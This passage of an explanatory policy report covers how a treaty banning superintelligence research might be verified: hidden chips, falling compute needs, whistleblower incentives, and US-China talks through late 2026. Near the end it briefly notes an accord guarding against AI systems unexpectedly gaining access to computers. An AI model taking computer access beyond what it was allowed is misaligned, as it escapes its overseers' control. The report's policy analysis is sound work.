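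| Hidden chips | Satellites, electricity records, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers | Satellites, electricity records, interviews and whistleblowers | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, with satellites in support |

Scher and colleagues make the strongest claim, having believed in 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it at once, but that advances in AI could undermine it. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, are more cautious. They describe six layers of verification, any one of which could check compliance by itself if fully developed. Three are technical: security features built into chips, taps that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. A determined state could probably get around all three. The other three are whistleblower programmes,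 interviews with staff and national intelligence, which need little new technology. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of these three unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

They describe the six layers as largely independent. If they are, and each has a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation, three layers together would have a 66 percent chance and six would have 88 percent. But whistleblowing and interviews both need an insider who will talk or can't lie well, and intelligence agencies often rely on such people too. A government that frightens its staff into silence might defeat all three, leaving their combined chance nearer 30 percent than 66. Taps and sensors depend less on insiders, but inspectors can't install them in a data centre they don't know about.

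### Research on a handful of chips

Finding hidden chips is the first of Koopmanschap and Barten's three tasks to fail as the number of chips needed for dangerous work falls, and research lowers that number. Scher and colleagues report that the operations needed to train a model of a given ability have fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continues, work that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 3,300 in a year, 1,100 in two years and 370 in three. Before the end of the sixth year it will take fewer than 16. A project just large enough for satellites to see now would be too small to see within a year. In the table's example, the run that takes 10,000 chips eight years would take them about three and a half months if its owner waited three years to start.

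Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Inspectors would have little warning of a similar discovery in a secret laboratory.

For these reasons the draft agreement would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Such research is the hardest part of the remainder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, which is half the draft's limit for an unmonitored group of chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all groups that small.

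This looks like a good example of the critics' third premise, but a promising idea does not always lead to a better model. Developers say many ideas that work in small experiments disappoint in large ones. Other research that Scher cites found that the benefits of several of the most important innovations depended on the scale of training. An evader who wants to know which ideas work therefore has to test them on more chips, which makes the project easier to find. If a project needs ten large tests and each has a 10 percent chance of exposing it, the overall chance of exposure is about 65 percent.

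Scher would have inspectors, or their software, review the code for each training run at the monitored data centres and look for important methods that nobody had published or declared before the ban. Someone who made a discovery in secret could not then use the largest data centres to develop it. The check would not stop an evader with a large hidden data centre, and Scher considers such data centres the most difficult challenge.

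He also expects a ban to stop most people from trying, because investors would leave, most researchers would obey the law, and the work would become stigmatized. He estimates that total effort would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative, and there is no comparable ban to test it against.

Even if 10 percent of research continued, a thousand times what Merkle thought would defeat a ban, the ban could still be very useful. If the rate of progress is proportional to effort, then with a tenth of the effort, work that takes 10,000 chips today would still take about 7,200 in three years, instead of 370 with full effort. That may be too optimistic, because the most capable people might carry on, and because losing nine-tenths of the researchers may not remove nine-tenths of the progress. If the rate falls only with the square root of effort, the work would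 take about 3,500 chips after three years. Inspectors would gain time in either case, but the number of chips needed for dangerous work would keep falling, so a partial ban on research would postpone the problem of small hidden projects without solving it.

### Watching the researchers

Scher thinks thousands or tens of thousands of people could advance the most powerful models. He lists 28 ways to enforce a research ban, some of which would do more to prevent violations than to detect them. Companies that already do work similar to the banned research might have to accept resident auditors, much as American nuclear power plants have had full-time government inspectors since 1978. Software could review their code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Other measures include interviews, international search warrants and undercover operations. Scher also mentions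 lie detectors, but scientists have not shown that these are reliable for screening.

He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report fraud 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in those cases, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards and asylum for the whistleblower's family.

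Scher warns that governments could use some of the other measures to spy on people, punish opponents or suppress legitimate research. He also leaves open exactly which research a treaty should ban, so he doesn't resolve the problem of definition that Reynolds raised. A broad ban on AI research would cover some ordinary computer science.

AI may soon do much of this research itself, and companies are already trying to automate it. Once they succeed, an evader would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. The project would have few employees who could expose it, and the small number of human experts would no longer limit what evaders could do. Monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but inspectors could monitor only the systems running on chips they can reach. Scher suggests preventing companies from training models that can do such research,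 for instance by limiting how much computer code the models learn from, but nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability. An agreement made before AI can do this research would therefore be considerably easier to verify than one made afterwards.

### Buying chips and rewarding insiders

The draft agreement offers reluctant countries security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which makes it partly a form of cooperative threat reduction. Governments could go further and buy unregistered chips, as the United States bought Kazakhstan's uranium. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, 2,000 chips would cost around $60 million and a million around $31 billion. This would make sense only once inspectors were tracking new production, because otherwise sellers could use the money to buy replacements.

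Grants could also help researchers move to permitted work, as the Moscow science centre's grants did for weapons scientists. Fewer AI researchers would probably need help, but they are much better paid than Russian physicists were in the 1990s, and Scher expects some evaders to act out of conviction. As in Russia, one person who refuses a grant may be enough to do harm.

Rewards for whistleblowers can work even if most insiders refuse them, because one who accepts may be enough to expose a secret project. If a project has 50 employees and a reward gives each of them a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 64 percent. With only five employees, it is about 10 percent.

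### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September 2026. Afterwards the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so the name doesn't imply an agreement about superintelligence in Scher's sense. China's foreign ministry said the two countries would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

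By mid-November the incident channel was not yet working, and the governments still relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on which ones to pass on. He thought a likely case was an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

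The channel could still be useful for verification later, because governments that have to report incidents need to know what their companies are doing. The yearly reports under the biological weapons treaty have the same benefit. But each government would decide what to report, and neither could check whether the other had left something out.

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne. He described no way to check this, which would be hard because a weapon that waits for a human order may look identical from outside to one that doesn't. Before the summit, Bessent had said the two sides would also discuss how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced models. Shared tests would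 be a small step towards the joint trials of monitoring methods that Daley recommends.

Limits on AI development looked much further away. At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anything to control or stifle the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The American public may be more receptive. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reports that in a poll from early October, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. But respondents who want slower development might not support inspections by foreigners.

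Researchers are preparing for a time when governments are more willing to cooperate. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how China and the United States might check each other's promises. The researchers argue that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more cross-border risks.

The most concrete checks so far are domestic and voluntary. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in September the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump that included independent audits and protections against AI systems unexpectedly gaining access to computers. *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* (Mediafax) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic later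 agreed on deadlines. Each was to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each was to adopt minimum internal standards and have an independent board committee review whether it was keeping to the accord. The companies choose and pay the auditors, and the reported terms don't give other governments access to the findings.
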